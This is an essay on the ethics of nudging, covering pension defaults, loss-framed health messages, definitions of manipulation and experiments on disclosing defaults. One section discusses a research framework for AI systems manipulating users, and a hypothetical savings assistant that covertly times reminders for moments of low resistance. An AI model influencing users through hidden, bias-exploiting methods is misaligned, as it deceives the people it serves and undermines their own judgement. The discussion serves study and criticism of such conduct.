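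This is good evidence that people struggle to choose investments that suit them, but it does not show that they save too little. Thaler and Sunstein are less convincing when they cite the 61% of Americans who were overweight or obese. Many of those people probably regretted how they ate, but some may have known the risks and preferred the food.

Barton and Grüne-Yanoff describe a broader challenge from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who argues that many choices that look irrational work well in the setting where people usually make them. For example, if most defaults are reasonable, an employee who never changes them saves a lot of time and is seldom worse off.

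Critics also point out that planners have biases of their own. Joshua Wright and Douglas Ginsburg, quoted in Law & Liberty's *More on Statism*, argue that if people make predictable errors, the question is whether individuals in markets or in government are better at correcting them. Officials also face the knowledge problem that Rizzo and Whitman (2009) describe in *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism*.

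Libertarian paternalists accept that planners make mistakes and treat this as a reason to prefer mild measures. Sunstein proposes as the "first (and only) law" of this kind of regulation that the best response to people's errors is usually a nudge, at least when nobody else is harmed. He also notes that competition can reward firms that exploit mistakes. For example, a bank that makes its overdraft fees easy to miss may take business from one that advertises them honestly. Firms may therefore steer customers even if the government leaves them alone. This answers critics who trust the market to correct people's errors, but not those who think governments would do even worse.

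### Does steering stop people learning?

People often learn by getting things wrong, so protecting them from their mistakes may keep them from learning. Klick and Mitchell (2006), in *Government Regulation of Irrationality*, call this "cognitive hazard", after moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care. If employees never suffer for ignoring their pension forms, they have less reason to read any form, and their inattention may get worse.

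Bovens argues that repeated nudging could leave people less able to run their own lives, an effect he calls "infantilisation". He compares it to a teacher shouting at her class. Shouting works at the time, but she may have to shout louder each month, and the children might have listened better if she had never started. He does not claim that nudging has this effect, and it might instead teach people something. Someone who eats well because of a cafeteria's layout may come to like vegetables and buy them at home.

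Bovens says that only evidence can settle the matter, and that it will be hard to get. Even if researchers found that people were less responsible in countries with more paternalistic policies, the irresponsibility might have come first and prompted the policies. The closest evidence on pensions is Choukhmane's finding that British workers who left an employer with automatic enrolment were less likely to join an opt-in pension at their next job. Cognitive hazard could explain this, but the workers may also have felt less need to join.

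The objection that nudges stop people from learning from their mistakes is weaker for pension defaults than for many other nudges. *The Consumer Protection Paradox* raises the same worry about consumer law, arguing that protection can distort the feedback that connects people's choices to their consequences. An employee who saves too little gets very little feedback for forty years, and by then it is too late to use it. Someone who overspends on groceries finds out by the end of the month, so correcting that mistake for them takes away a better chance to learn.

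Klick and Mitchell accept some paternalism. They want regulators to compare the harm a bias does with how much protecting people from it will worsen the bias, and to consider whether education would work instead. For pensions, this comparison probably favours the default.

### Who controls the people doing the steering?

The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff objects to the power that nudging gives to governments. He relies on the republican theory of freedom, which holds that people are unfree whenever somebody has power over them that they do not control, even if that person never uses it. A servant with a kind master is still unfree on this view. *The Power to Nudge* (Schmidt, 2017) quotes Grüne-Yanoff's conclusion that "the mere mandate to enact these policies decreases liberty".

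Andreas Schmidt accepts the theory but rejects the conclusion. He borrows an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit, in which someone who wants to eat less sugar gives their partner the key to the sweet cupboard and can have it back at a day's notice. The partner interferes, but on terms the first person has set. Schmidt argues that citizens can control nudges in the same way if the government is open about them and answers to voters. He adds that companies already nudge people without such control, so public nudges may reduce uncontrolled power in people's lives. For instance, a law could require airlines to leave the box for travel insurance unticked.

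This is a good defence of Britain's pension policy, which Parliament passed and can repeal. It is weaker for an American employer who chooses a default contribution rate, because the staff did not elect the employer. Those who dislike the scheme can only complain, opt out or look for another job.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objects that nudging is disrespectful even when it helps. Reviewing Sunstein's book *Why Nudge?* for The New York Review of Books in 2014, he complained that a pension default takes advantage of his inertia "instead of teaching me to think actively about retirement". He likens this to the insult that the philosopher Bernard Williams saw in "Government House utilitarianism", in which colonial rulers who believed that they understood morality gave everybody else simplified rules to follow. For Waldron, making their own choices is part of people's self-respect,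 and a nudge lets somebody else use those choices as a tool.

According to Waldron, Sunstein answers that people who talk about autonomy are really making a quick judgment about welfare. Waldron finds this "tone-deaf". He thinks autonomy is a principle about how people pursue what they want, so giving them what they want does not satisfy it. Sunstein does better when he asks what could be insulting about automatic enrolment that anyone can leave. Waldron admits that such policies look sensible one at a time, but he dislikes the thought of living in a "nudge-world", where somebody has arranged almost every decision. Dignity is therefore a poor reason to abolish one pension default, though it does give us good reason to ask how many other choices the same institution is steering.

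### The slide to stronger measures

Some critics fear a slippery slope, in which governments that start with pension defaults end up banning cigarettes. Sunstein and Thaler reply that planners often can't avoid the first step, because they have to choose some default, and that the right to opt out makes the slope much less steep. They add, teasingly, that anyone who fears a slippery slope must think planners lack self-control, in which case other people probably lack it too. This last reply is weak, because planners with poor self-control are exactly what the critics fear.

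The history of pension defaults suggests that nudges can lead to compulsion, but that most of it has fallen on employers. The contribution increases in Save More Tomorrow were at first voluntary, then became automatic, and American law now requires most new 401(k) plans to include them. Employees can still refuse them. Waldron expected something like this, remarking in The New York Review of Books that soft paternalism for consumers might require hard regulation of businesses.

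Siipi (2024), in *Danger of Slippery Slopes in Nudge Research*, is more worried about a slide from good nudges to bad ones. Researchers define both nudging and manipulation so broadly that the two overlap, and someone who approves of nudges in general may come to approve of manipulative ones. The slide can also happen in small steps, each seemingly close to the last. A bank might start with a preset savings transfer, add a reminder, reword the reminder as a loss and then send it when the customer is tired. No step removes an option, so the right to opt out does not stop the slide. Siipi recommends "firebreaks", such as requiring researchers to justify ethically what they develop.

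### Boosts and required choices

Critics of steering have two main alternatives. One is a boost, an intervention that builds a person's skill at deciding. For example, a hospital could teach patients to restate every risk as a count of people, so that "90% survive" becomes "out of 100 patients, 90 live and 10 die". A patient who does this routinely is harder to sway by quoting only the survival rate or only the death rate, and can use the skill long after leaving the hospital. Grüne-Yanoff and the psychologist Ralph Hertwig contrasted boosts with nudges in a 2016 paper.

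Boosts avoid most of the objections about learning and dignity, but they often fail to change what people do, since people can know what to do and still put it off. Waldron repeats Thaler and Sunstein's observation that employees leave pension seminars keen to save more and then do not follow through. Teaching people about risks can also fail because they tend to ignore bad news about themselves. In an experiment that Sunstein describes, Tali Sharot and colleagues asked people how likely they were to suffer misfortunes such as robbery or Alzheimer's disease, then told them the true average. People changed their estimates more when the news was better than they had expected.

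Boosts are more promising when the person lacks knowledge and the same decision keeps coming up. Goda and colleagues found that financial literacy predicted who was passive under opt-in enrolment but not under automatic enrolment, so teaching may matter more where there is no helpful default. Sunstein also reports that people who answered survey questions about overdraft fees were less likely to pay one in the following month, and that answering several surveys reduced fees for up to two years. Drawing customers' attention to the fees apparently helped them avoid paying, without anyone teaching them anything or choosing for them.

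The other alternative is to require an active choice, so that new employees have to say whether they want the pension. Hausman and Welch approve of this because it counteracts procrastination without pushing people towards either answer. Results at the company that set its new staff a deadline suggest that it also works fairly well. Fewer people join than under automatic enrolment, but this isn't necessarily a fault, since some of those who decline may really not want the pension.

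Requiring or urging people to choose works less well when the choice is complicated. After Sweden partly privatised its state pension, the government offered more than 450 investment funds and ran a large publicity campaign urging people to pick their own. Very few took the default fund. The most popular choice, with about 5% of the market, invested mainly in internet stocks. In 2003, Sunstein and Thaler thought it was too soon to judge how well people had chosen, but they doubted that offering 450 options was sensible. They also cited a study in which employees were slower to join pensions that offered more funds.

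Sunstein and Thaler suggest deciding how much choice to offer by asking whether people know what they want, whether they can tell what each option would mean for them, whether they want different things, and whether they enjoy choosing. The two differ on the last question, since one likes reading wine lists and the other can't stand it.

For pensions, the answers to these questions suggest different methods for different parts of the decision. Whether to join is a yes-or-no question, and the right answer depends on things the employee knows best, such as their debts and how long they expect to stay. An employer could therefore reasonably require employees to answer it. Choosing a fund requires technical knowledge that few employees have, so a good default will probably serve most of them better than a long menu.

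### Is open compulsion more respectful?

Sarah Conly thinks libertarian paternalists are too timid. In *Against Autonomy* (2013), she defends laws that compel people for their own good when those laws do more good than harm, and she includes a ban on cigarettes among them. She also denies that nudging is more respectful than compulsion, because nudgers claim to respect people's ability to choose, but in practice "we outmaneuver them by appealing to their irrationality". If people are bad at certain decisions, she would rather we admit it and pass a law.

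An example from Hausman and Welch supports her on this point. A driver who wears a seat belt to avoid a fine knows the law and has decided to obey it. Suppose that subliminal messages worked and the government used them during television programmes to make people brush their teeth. The viewers would have more legal freedom than the driver but less control over their own thinking. Gingerich (2015) quotes Hausman and Welch as saying that attempts to undermine people's control over their deliberation are, at first sight, as threatening to liberty "as is overt coercion".

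A pension default is much less sinister than a subliminal message, because employees can find out about it and opt out. Thaler and Sunstein also accept the publicity principle, the rule that nobody should use a method they would be unwilling to defend in public. But Conly's criticism still applies to an employer who expects the default to work only because employees won't think about it.

Her own solution has a serious drawback when the planner is wrong about somebody. Sunstein and Thaler reply to "enthusiastic paternalists" that planners have biases too, and that the right to opt out protects people from them. In Goldin and Reck's data, most of the young, low-paid employees whose choices did not depend on the default preferred not to join. A compulsory pension would be more open with them than a default is, but it would still take their money, even if they needed it for rent.

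Sunstein and Thaler would allow compulsion when a person's free choice is "demonstrably inconsistent" with that person's welfare. So in practice they disagree with Conly about how often this is the case and how much proof a government needs.

### Pension defaults and loss-framed messages

The table shows how each position applies to the two main examples. Few of these critics discuss loss-framed health letters directly, so several entries in the last column follow from their general arguments.

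| Position | Pension default | Loss-framed health message |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarian paternalism | Acceptable if it suits most staff and leaving is easy | Acceptable if it is accurate and helps the reader |
| Hausman and Welch | Permissible where some default is unavoidable, but still a form of control | Objectionable if it replaces the reader's own judgment |
| Lost learning | Tolerable, because people learn about retirement too late | Worse if it discourages people from weighing risks themselves |
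| Republican objection | Acceptable if the people affected can control the policy | Acceptable from an open, accountable health service |
| Waldron | Sensible taken alone, worrying as part of a nudge-world | Demeaning if it selects facts for their effect |
| Supporters of boosts | Second best to teaching people to plan | Second best to teaching people to read risks |
| Conly | Too weak if saving is important enough to require | Too weak if the danger is serious enough for a law |

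Critics disagree about loss framing more than the table suggests. Bovens thinks a message leaves people's autonomy intact if it gives them a reason to act or makes a reason they already have more vivid. A letter saying that a missed test could mean finding a cancer too late may do only that. He is more suspicious when the sender chooses the wording for its known effect and the reader doesn't realise this.

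Waldron objects to official warnings that are true but tell people little about their own risk. He notes in The New York Review of Books that Americans reported about 112 million episodes of drunk driving a year, while crashes involving drunk drivers killed 10,228 people in 2010, or roughly one death for every 11,000 episodes. Campaigners prefer to say that alcohol is responsible for 31% of traffic deaths, which sounds far more alarming but does not tell a driver how dangerous one trip home would be. A campaigner could answer that one death in 11,000 trips is still far too many, which is a good reason to discourage drunk driving but not to keep the number from drivers.

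Hausman and Welch, who come closest to a direct verdict, distinguish persuading people with facts and valid arguments from using loss aversion to get them to choose something they do not think best. By this standard, a loss-framed letter is acceptable if it helps readers see why they should be screened, and objectionable if it is meant to work whether or not they are convinced.

The argument that steering is unavoidable also supports loss framing less than it supports a pension default. An employee who does nothing must be either in the pension or out of it. But a letter about an operation can state both the survival rate and the death rate, so a hospital that gives only the more persuasive number cannot claim it had no alternative.

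## Can influence that benefits a person still be manipulation?

Most philosophers who have tried to define manipulation think that influence can benefit a person and still be manipulation. Their definitions depend on how the influence works or what the influencer was trying to do, and a good outcome changes neither. The claim that helpful influence isn't manipulation therefore has little support. The other version of the paternalistic exception, that it is manipulation but the benefit can justify it, has much more support. It is less clear whether pension defaults and loss-framed letters are manipulation at all.

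### A friend and a medical test

Paul is 60 and keeps putting off a bowel cancer test that his doctor has recommended. Reminders from his friend Ruth have had no effect. In one version of the story, she lies to him, saying that a man they knew at school has just died of the disease. In another, she rings him late at night and truthfully describes a death from bowel cancer until he is far more frightened than she thinks the risk deserves. In both versions, Ruth gains nothing for herself, and Paul books the test, which finds a cancer early enough to treat.

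### Definitions that mention somebody's interests

If manipulation has to harm its target, whether Ruth manipulated Paul depends on luck. She may have saved his life, so by this definition she did not manipulate him, but if the test had injured him, the same words would have been manipulation. The definition also implies that nudges that help people are never manipulative. Yet as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people who agree that paternalistic nudges help still argue about whether they are wrongfully manipulative.

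Other definitions require the manipulator to gain. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes one written for language models, which requires the person's response to benefit the AI system in some way. Under a similar rule for people, Ruth's phone call is not manipulation. But if the clinic paid her £10 for every patient she sent, the same call would be manipulation, although nothing would change for Paul.

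Anne Barnhill says in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, a workshop draft, that manipulation can be in the target's best interests, although her definition's mention of self-interest seems to suggest otherwise. In her example, a stubborn heart patient refuses his medicine until a nurse says flirtatiously, "You're not going to make me beg, are you?" He takes it and is better off, but Barnhill still thinks the nurse manipulated him. Because of this case, she rejects a definition that requires the target to act against their own interests.

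Barnhill requires only that the lapse in belief, desire or emotion be of a kind that is "typically not in [the target's] self-interest", or is likely not to be in the situation at hand. "Typically" applies to the kind of lapse, so a particular lapse can benefit someone and still count. Panic usually leads to bad decisions, so Ruth probably manipulated Paul when she terrified him, even though he benefited. Ruth's lie doesn't count as manipulation, but only because Barnhill treats plain lying as a separate kind of influence. *Interpersonal Manipulation* therefore overstates Barnhill's view when it describes her as requiring that manipulation hurt the target's self-interest.

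Barnhill's definition is hard to apply to a pension default. An employee who never opts out is letting inertia decide, which is often against a person's interests, as when someone keeps paying for a forgotten subscription. The same employee is also going along with an employer's pension scheme, which usually isn't against a person's interests. The definition doesn't specify which description to use.

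### Definitions that look only at the method

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. In their account, a manipulator covertly exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. This fits Ruth's lie, but Paul may know that she is trying to scare him when she rings at midnight. The usual objection is that people often see manipulation happening. Barnhill gives the example of a woman who cancels a trip to Brazil because her father makes her feel so guilty about it, even though she may know exactly what he is doing.

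In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) defines manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. For example, a belief should be true, and fear should match the danger. Whether an act is manipulative depends on the influencer's own view of these ideals, so if Ruth had thought that bowel cancer deserved all the fear she caused, her call would not have been manipulation. Noggle would call it "non-rational counselling", like describing a famine vividly so that a listener feels as sad about it as the speaker thinks they should.

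In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) objects that Noggle overlooks paternalistic manipulation, in which the manipulator wants the target to do something that really is sensible. The objection doesn't seem to work for Ruth's lie. She wants Paul to make the right decision, but she uses a belief she knows is false to get him to make it, which is enough to count as manipulation on Noggle's account.

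Michael Klenk defines manipulation as choosing a method of influence without caring whether it shows the other person any reason to do what the manipulator wants. Sunstein defines it as influence that does too little to engage a person's capacity for reflection. His definition can give a different answer about the lie, because Paul might think hard about the news of his old schoolmate's death and go wrong only because the news was false.

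The table shows how each definition applies to what Ruth did.

| What makes influence manipulation | The lie | The late-night call |
|---|---|---|
| It harms the target | No | No |
| It benefits the influencer | No | No |
| It causes lapses typically against the target's interests | No, because plain lies don't count | Yes |
| It is hidden | Yes | Only if Paul doesn't see what Ruth is doing |
| It aims at faulty beliefs, desires or emotions | Yes | Yes |
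| It engages reflection too little | Unclear | Yes |
| It disregards whether the target sees a reason | Yes | Yes |

Only the definitions in the top two rows clear Ruth of both charges because of who gained or lost. In the bottom four, the answers would be the same if the test had found nothing. According to the philosopher Massimo Renzo, a good result makes no difference because a manipulator interferes with someone's efforts to respond to reasons, which can lead the person to do the right thing for the wrong reason. Paul had a good reason to be tested, his doctor's advice, but in the first version he went because of a death that never happened.

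There may be no correct definition of manipulation. *An Elusive Concept* (2025), a chapter by Shlomo Cohen, reviews the main attempts to define it and raises the suspicion that none can succeed. According to Jongepier and Klenk, in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, Barnhill has suggested that philosophers spend less time on whether an influence is really manipulation, and instead ask what worries people when they call it that and whether the worry is justified. For Ruth, this means asking about the lie and the panic separately, which is probably more useful to her than deciding whether the word applies.

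### Can a benefit outweigh the wrong?

There are three main views of how wrong manipulation is, and they lead to different advice for Ruth.

- Manipulation is always wrong, whatever the consequences. Ruth should have let Paul miss his test if honesty didn't work.
- Manipulation always counts against an act, but something else can outweigh it. Philosophers call this being wrong "pro tanto". Ruth may have acted rightly, but it would have been better to offer to drive Paul to the clinic, if that would have worked.
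- People should presume that manipulation is wrong, but in some situations the objection disappears completely, as it does when a footballer fakes a pass. If this is one of them, Ruth had no reason to look for another method.

Few philosophers hold the first view, because it would forbid an interrogator to trick a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. None of the definitions in the table requires it, since someone can accept any of them and still think that saving Paul's life matters more than avoiding a dishonest phone call.

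The second view best explains most paternalistic cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend manipulates her into sticking to her decision. Plausibly, he did nothing wrong overall, but an honest way of helping her would have been better. Renzo offers a reason why the manipulation is still objectionable. Even if I manipulate you towards a goal you already have, he says, "I am still imposing my end on you", because I don't leave you free to decide whether and how to pursue it.

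Gorin thinks paternalistic manipulation is sometimes not even pro tanto wrong. He imagines a doctor who uses a framing effect to help a severely depressed patient make the decision she would endorse on reflection but finds difficult in her present state. He excuses the doctor because the patient isn't responding well to reasons at the time and because she has good reasons of her own for the choice.

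This exception is narrow. An employee who wants a pension but never fills in the form meets Gorin's second condition. The employee probably doesn't meet the first, because most people who put off paperwork can still respond to a good argument. If ordinary procrastination were enough, the exception would allow benevolent manipulation of almost any adult.

Two other philosophers doubt that manipulation is especially bad. Sophie Gibert argues that it is wrong only when it violates some other right. Ruth's lie might violate Paul's right not to be deceived, but her phone call might not violate any right. Cohen says manipulation isn't even typically bad, partly because he counts small kindnesses as manipulation, such as using charm to put a nervous guest at ease. But if the word covers such kindnesses, calling a health letter manipulative is barely a criticism, and critics of nudging would have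 to say what else is wrong with the letter.

### Do defaults and loss frames give people reasons?

A blog post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, an ethics institute, contrasts two ways of getting a friend to save more for retirement. One is to work out with her how much a little extra each month would grow, which the post says gives her reasons to save more. The other is to change the default on her form, which it says bypasses her reasoning.

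The philosopher Neil Levy argues in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019) that well-designed nudges do give people reasons. A default is often an implicit recommendation, and it is not irrational to follow one. Levy thinks frames work the same way, so a patient who hears "90% survive" may reasonably conclude that the surgeon favours the operation.

Levy discusses an experiment in which researchers asked lung specialists whether they would order a CT scan for a patient. When nobody had ordered one yet, 54% said they would, but 71% let the scan go ahead when another doctor had already ordered it. The researchers attributed the difference to bias, because the patient's symptoms were the same. Levy replies that another doctor's decision is also evidence about what the patient needs.

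People also rely more on defaults when they are tired or busy. Levy thinks this may be sensible, even if it looks lazy, because someone too tired to judge a question well has more reason to trust somebody else's judgement. If he is right, a pension default is like advice, which can be good or bad. He also argues that refusing to nudge can threaten people's autonomy, because it withholds good reasons from them.

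Grundmann (2021), in *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging*, accepts that Levy's explanation could fit many nudges but doubts that it is usually the true one. Suppose a supermarket tells customers that its shelves are arranged at random. Placing a product at eye level then no longer suggests a recommendation, but Grundmann expects people to keep choosing eye-level products slightly more often because they are easier to reach. He also notes that doctors and politicians have long urged people to become organ donors, yet changing the default has a stronger effect. If a default were only a hint of a recommendation, it should not work better than an open one. Frames also affect people thinking about imaginary cases, where nobody is recommending anything.

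The evidence on defaults partly supports both philosophers. Grundmann cites a review that found implicit recommendations and status quo bias to be the most important causes of default effects. But the German pension study suggests that advice cannot be the whole explanation, so Levy's argument probably accounts for only part of a pension default's effect.

A nudge that supplies a good reason may still be manipulative. The philosopher Claudia Mills says manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers", valued for what they make people do. She has bad reasons in mind, but Gorin points out that a good reason can be an equally effective lever. He imagines someone who plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months and spends the time until then giving you sensible advice and sound arguments to win your trust. Then they have to leave the country and never tell the lie. If you later read about the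 plan in their diary, you could fairly say they had been manipulating you, even though everything they told you was true.

A loss-framed health letter can therefore be true, relevant and still manipulative. Suppose a clinic tries 20 wordings and sends whichever brings in the most bookings, without checking whether it helps patients understand the test. The winning letter might contain a good reason, but only by luck. Klenk's definition would probably count this as manipulation, while a clinic that sent the same letter because it explained the risk clearly would not be manipulating anyone. Patients can't tell the difference from the letter alone, so they would need to know how each clinic chose it.

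The right to opt out of a default shows that it isn't coercion, but it could still be manipulation. The philosopher Joseph Raz argues that manipulation, unlike coercion, doesn't interfere with a person's options and instead "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". A common defence of nudging, Sunstein's argument that nudges leave people's agency intact because people keep their freedom of choice, therefore doesn't rule out manipulation.

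The other defence is that some influence is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia answers this with the example of a man on a crowded train who is bound to bump into somebody, and who uses this as cover to shove a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. He could have avoided that shove even though some bumping was inevitable.

An employer can do a lot to keep a pension default from being manipulative by explaining in the joining letter why the default exists and how to opt out. The influence is then open, creates no false belief, and comes with a reason. Only a definition based on how much employees reflect is still likely to count it as manipulation, because many will never read the letter. Levy's defence doesn't cover the savings assistant that times its reminders for moments of low resistance, because the time a message arrives is not a reason to save.

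### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Most of these definitions assume a manipulator who wants something, so they are awkward to apply to software. Carroll and colleagues propose describing manipulation by AI systems along four axes.

- **Incentives.** A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would increase its reward during training. For example, a video service that earns reward for viewing time may gain by making its users' tastes more predictable.
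- **Intent.** A system intends to influence someone if it makes sense to describe it as planning how the influence will serve an objective. This separates a systematic pattern from an accident, and implies nothing about whether the system has a mind.
- **Covertness.** This is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change what they do, believe or prefer.
- **Harm.** This depends on whether the person ends up worse off, and compared with what.

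A system can rank high on one axis and low on another. For example, it may have an incentive to manipulate people but never learn how. Covertness is hard to measure, because asking users whether a system influenced them may prompt them to say yes. Even a system's designers may not understand what it is doing.

On the harm axis, Carroll and colleagues say that paternalistic nudges might count as "beneficial manipulations". Their example is organ donation, where registrations rise when people are donors unless they opt out (the paper accidentally reverses this). A pension default would have been a better example, since organ donation benefits other people. They add that even beneficial manipulation might be harmful because it overrides people's autonomy or deliberation. If that counts as harm, a system could harm its users even while making them richer and healthier.

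Even a narrower idea of harm needs a baseline to compare the result with. Carroll and colleagues cite a definition by Richens and colleagues, under which an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. One simple baseline is how the person was before the system began to influence them, but this treats any big change as harm. People change anyway, often for the better, as when a news service corrects a reader's mistake. Another approach is to estimate how the person would have changed without the system, which nobody can observe directly.

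Whether an influence leaves someone better or worse off can depend on the baseline used for comparison. Suppose a user benefits from saving more, and their monthly savings rise from £20 to £60 in the year after they install a savings assistant. Without the assistant, a pay rise would have led them to save £50 a month. With an assistant that openly asked how much they wanted to save and then reminded them, they would have saved £70.

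| Baseline | Effect of the assistant on monthly saving |
|---|---|
| What the user saved at the start | £40 more |
| What they would have saved with no assistant | £10 more |
| What they would have saved with an open assistant | £10 less |

Richens and colleagues' definition fits either of the last two rows, because "without it" could mean without the assistant or without its covert methods. The middle row is the right one for judging whether the user benefits from having the assistant. The bottom row matters more for deciding whether a benefit excuses manipulation, because a covert method that does worse than an honest one has no benefit that could excuse it.

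Early estimates of how much automatic enrolment adds to saving were too high for a similar reason. They left out how much opt-in employees would later save on their own. A developer who compares users only with how they were when they installed the app would likewise credit the assistant with improvements that came from pay rises.

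## Does a bias have to be used covertly to work?

Defaults, at least, usually don't have to be covert to work. In most experiments, people who know that an option was preselected for them choose it about as often as people who don't. But most of this evidence comes from small choices made online, and a few experiments found that disclosure weakened the default or annoyed people. Researchers know much less about other methods, and some of those methods, such as subliminal images, depend on people not noticing them.

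### What can be hidden

Someone who influences another person can hide four things: that the influence is happening, how it works, what it is for and who is behind it. Staff who never noticed the painting of eyes above the office coffee pot knew none of these. A pension default hides less. New Nest members hear about it first from their employer and then by letter, so they know about the enrolment and who arranged it, and can easily guess its purpose. Fewer probably realise that the scheme relies on most people never getting round to leaving.

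Michaelsen (2024) reviews the experiments in *Transparency and nudging* and suggests that, to prevent manipulation, it matters most that people know a nudge is present and what it is meant to make them do. That may be enough for a pension default, but it is too little for the savings assistant. If the complaint is that somebody is exploiting a bias, the most important thing to disclose is the method. A notice saying "We send this reminder to help you save more" would meet both of Michaelsen's conditions without revealing that the assistant had picked the hour when the user was least likely to object.

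### Announcing a policy and noticing each instance

A government could announce that it will fight obesity by inserting subliminal pictures of happy carrot-eaters into television programmes. Viewers would then know the method, the purpose and who was responsible, but could never tell when the pictures appeared. Bovens says such a policy has "type interference transparency" but lacks "token interference transparency", which requires that people can notice each instance as it occurs. A cafeteria that puts its fruit first can have both, because customers can see where the fruit is.

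Bovens expects that a sign beside the fruit explaining why it is there would weaken the effect, because these techniques "work best in the dark". He doesn't insist on one, as long as a watchful person could in principle spot each nudge, work out its purpose and speak out if the government went too far. Nobody could do this with subliminal images, so a government allowed to use them to promote carrots might also use them to promote its own re-election. A 2011 House of Lords report reached a similar compromise, judging direct disclosure ethically preferable but accepting nudges that a perceptive person could discern, partly because fuller disclosure might make them less effective.

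This standard is easier to meet with the layout of a cafeteria than with the timing of a message. The savings assistant's user sees only that a reminder arrived at ten at night. To suspect anything, they would have to notice a pattern over several months or compare their reminders with other users'.

Noticing a nudge is also different from being able to resist it. De Marco and Douglas, in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, argue that a nudge can be easy to resist without being transparent. For instance, someone who hates fruit can walk past a fruit display without realising that anybody arranged it.

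Thaler and Sunstein take their publicity principle, which rules out methods that people wouldn't defend in public, from the philosopher John Rawls. He argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that a society's principles of justice must be ones that everybody can know about and accept. Thaler and Sunstein turn this into a weaker test for officials, who can pass it without disclosing a method as long as they would defend it if a journalist found out. Some AI developers apply similar tests to their systems.

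The principle also permits more than Thaler and Sunstein want. A government that openly defended its carrot campaign would satisfy it, but Bovens notes that Thaler and Sunstein would still object to the images as "invisible and thus impossible to monitor". They therefore need a further rule that people must be able to detect each instance. The principle is more useful against an employer who would be embarrassed to state at the top of the joining letter that it is counting on employees not to read it.

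### Telling people about a default

Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning*, tested whether defaults still influence people who are told about them. They asked alumni of Carnegie Mellon University and readers of The New York Times to fill in a hypothetical advance directive, a document that records what treatment someone wants if they become too ill to say. (The paper gives the number of participants as 758 in one place and 1,027 in another.) The form covered five treatments, including dialysis and feeding tubes, and already had an answer ticked for each. Participants were randomly given either a form that accepted the treatments to prolong life or one that declined them to avoid discomfort. Some learned about the defaults before filling in the form and others only afterwards. Everyone then filled in a second form with nothing ticked.

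The table shows how often participants chose comfort, averaged over the five treatments.

| When they chose | Comfort was the default | Prolonging life was the default | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning about the default | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 points |
| After learning about the default | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 points |
| On a blank second form, after learning about the first | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 points |

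A little over half of the effect remained despite the warning. This is a rough estimate, because dialysis was the only treatment for which the default had a statistically significant effect on its own among participants who were warned first. The warning also told participants that others were getting the opposite default, so they had little reason to read the ticks as advice, and the default probably kept working for some other reason. The last row is perhaps more surprising, because the old default still influenced people who knew about it and were given a blank form.

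The difference shrank mainly because people with the life-prolonging default moved towards comfort once they knew about the default. Over three quarters of participants had said their overall goal was comfort. The warning may therefore have mostly helped people resist a default that didn't suit them, although the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

Michaelsen singles out a 2018 experiment by Hendrik Bruns and four co-authors for its comparatively high stakes. The researchers gave 498 students in Rotterdam and Hamburg €10 each and let them donate some of it to a fund that buys and cancels carbon emission permits. Students gave €1.82 on average without a default and €2.95 when the screen showed a preset donation of €8. Only about one in eight students with this default gave the full €8, but the share who gave anything rose from 52% to 71%.

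Other students saw the same default with an explanation. Those who read that it might influence their decision gave an average of €3.04, those who read that it was meant to encourage higher contributions gave €2.92, and those who read both gave €2.85. None of these averages differed significantly from the €2.95 given by students who saw the default without an explanation.

### When disclosure weakens the effect

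*Do nudges crowd out prosocial behavior?* (Gråd, Erlandsson and Tinghög, 2021) found that disclosure weakened a default much more. In an online experiment, 1,098 people received a bonus of 50 cents, which they could keep or donate to UNICEF. Without a nudge, 46% donated something. This rose to 62% when donating was the default, but only to 50% when a message also explained that organisations often use defaults to change people's behaviour. Disclosure therefore removed about three quarters of the default's effect, though the result was only just statistically significant. Disclosure made no significant difference to the two other nudges tested, a statement that most people donate and a question about what was morally right.

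About two thirds of the people who saw a nudge said it was an attempt to manipulate them. This group donated about as often as people who saw no nudge, so the nudges seem to have worked only on the rest. But the researchers asked about manipulation after people had decided whether to donate, so some who kept the money may have called the nudge manipulative to justify their choice.

Resentment can also make people turn down something they want. Gråd and colleagues cite a study by Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein in which some people refused a savings programme because the government used a nudge to promote it, even though they thought the programme was desirable. Chew (2023), a conference poster about planning future medical care, reports more resentment among people who learned of a default that went against their preference than among those who had no default.

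### How far the evidence goes

The largest review of these experiments found no sign that disclosure weakens nudges on average. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) pooled 117 comparisons from 23 publications, with 15,855 participants. Disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more than undisclosed ones, by 0.12 standard deviations. This would put the average person who received the disclosure ahead of about 55% of those who didn't.

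That small advantage may not be real. It disappeared when the team looked only at studies that included a group with no nudge, and different corrections for publication bias produced estimates from slightly below zero to 0.40. The review is also mostly about one method, since 88% of the comparisons involved defaults. Only two of the 23 publications reported experiments that weren't run in a laboratory or online.

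Another problem is that many participants don't take in the disclosure. Michaelsen reports that in several studies, only about half or fewer could answer simple questions about it. In one pair of experiments, about a third of participants noticed an undisclosed default, and this rose only to almost 60% when a message pointed it out.

Suppose that a default raises take-up by 20 percentage points among people who don't notice it and has no effect on those who do. If a third of people notice it without being told, the average rise is

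2/3 × 20 = 13.3 points

If a message increases the share who notice to 60%, the rise becomes

0.4 × 20 = 8 points

Even if awareness destroyed the effect completely, the experiment would show a drop of only about five points, which a study of 200 people would probably miss. But Michaelsen mentions some studies in which people who understood the nudge behaved much like everyone else, so this extreme case is unlikely.

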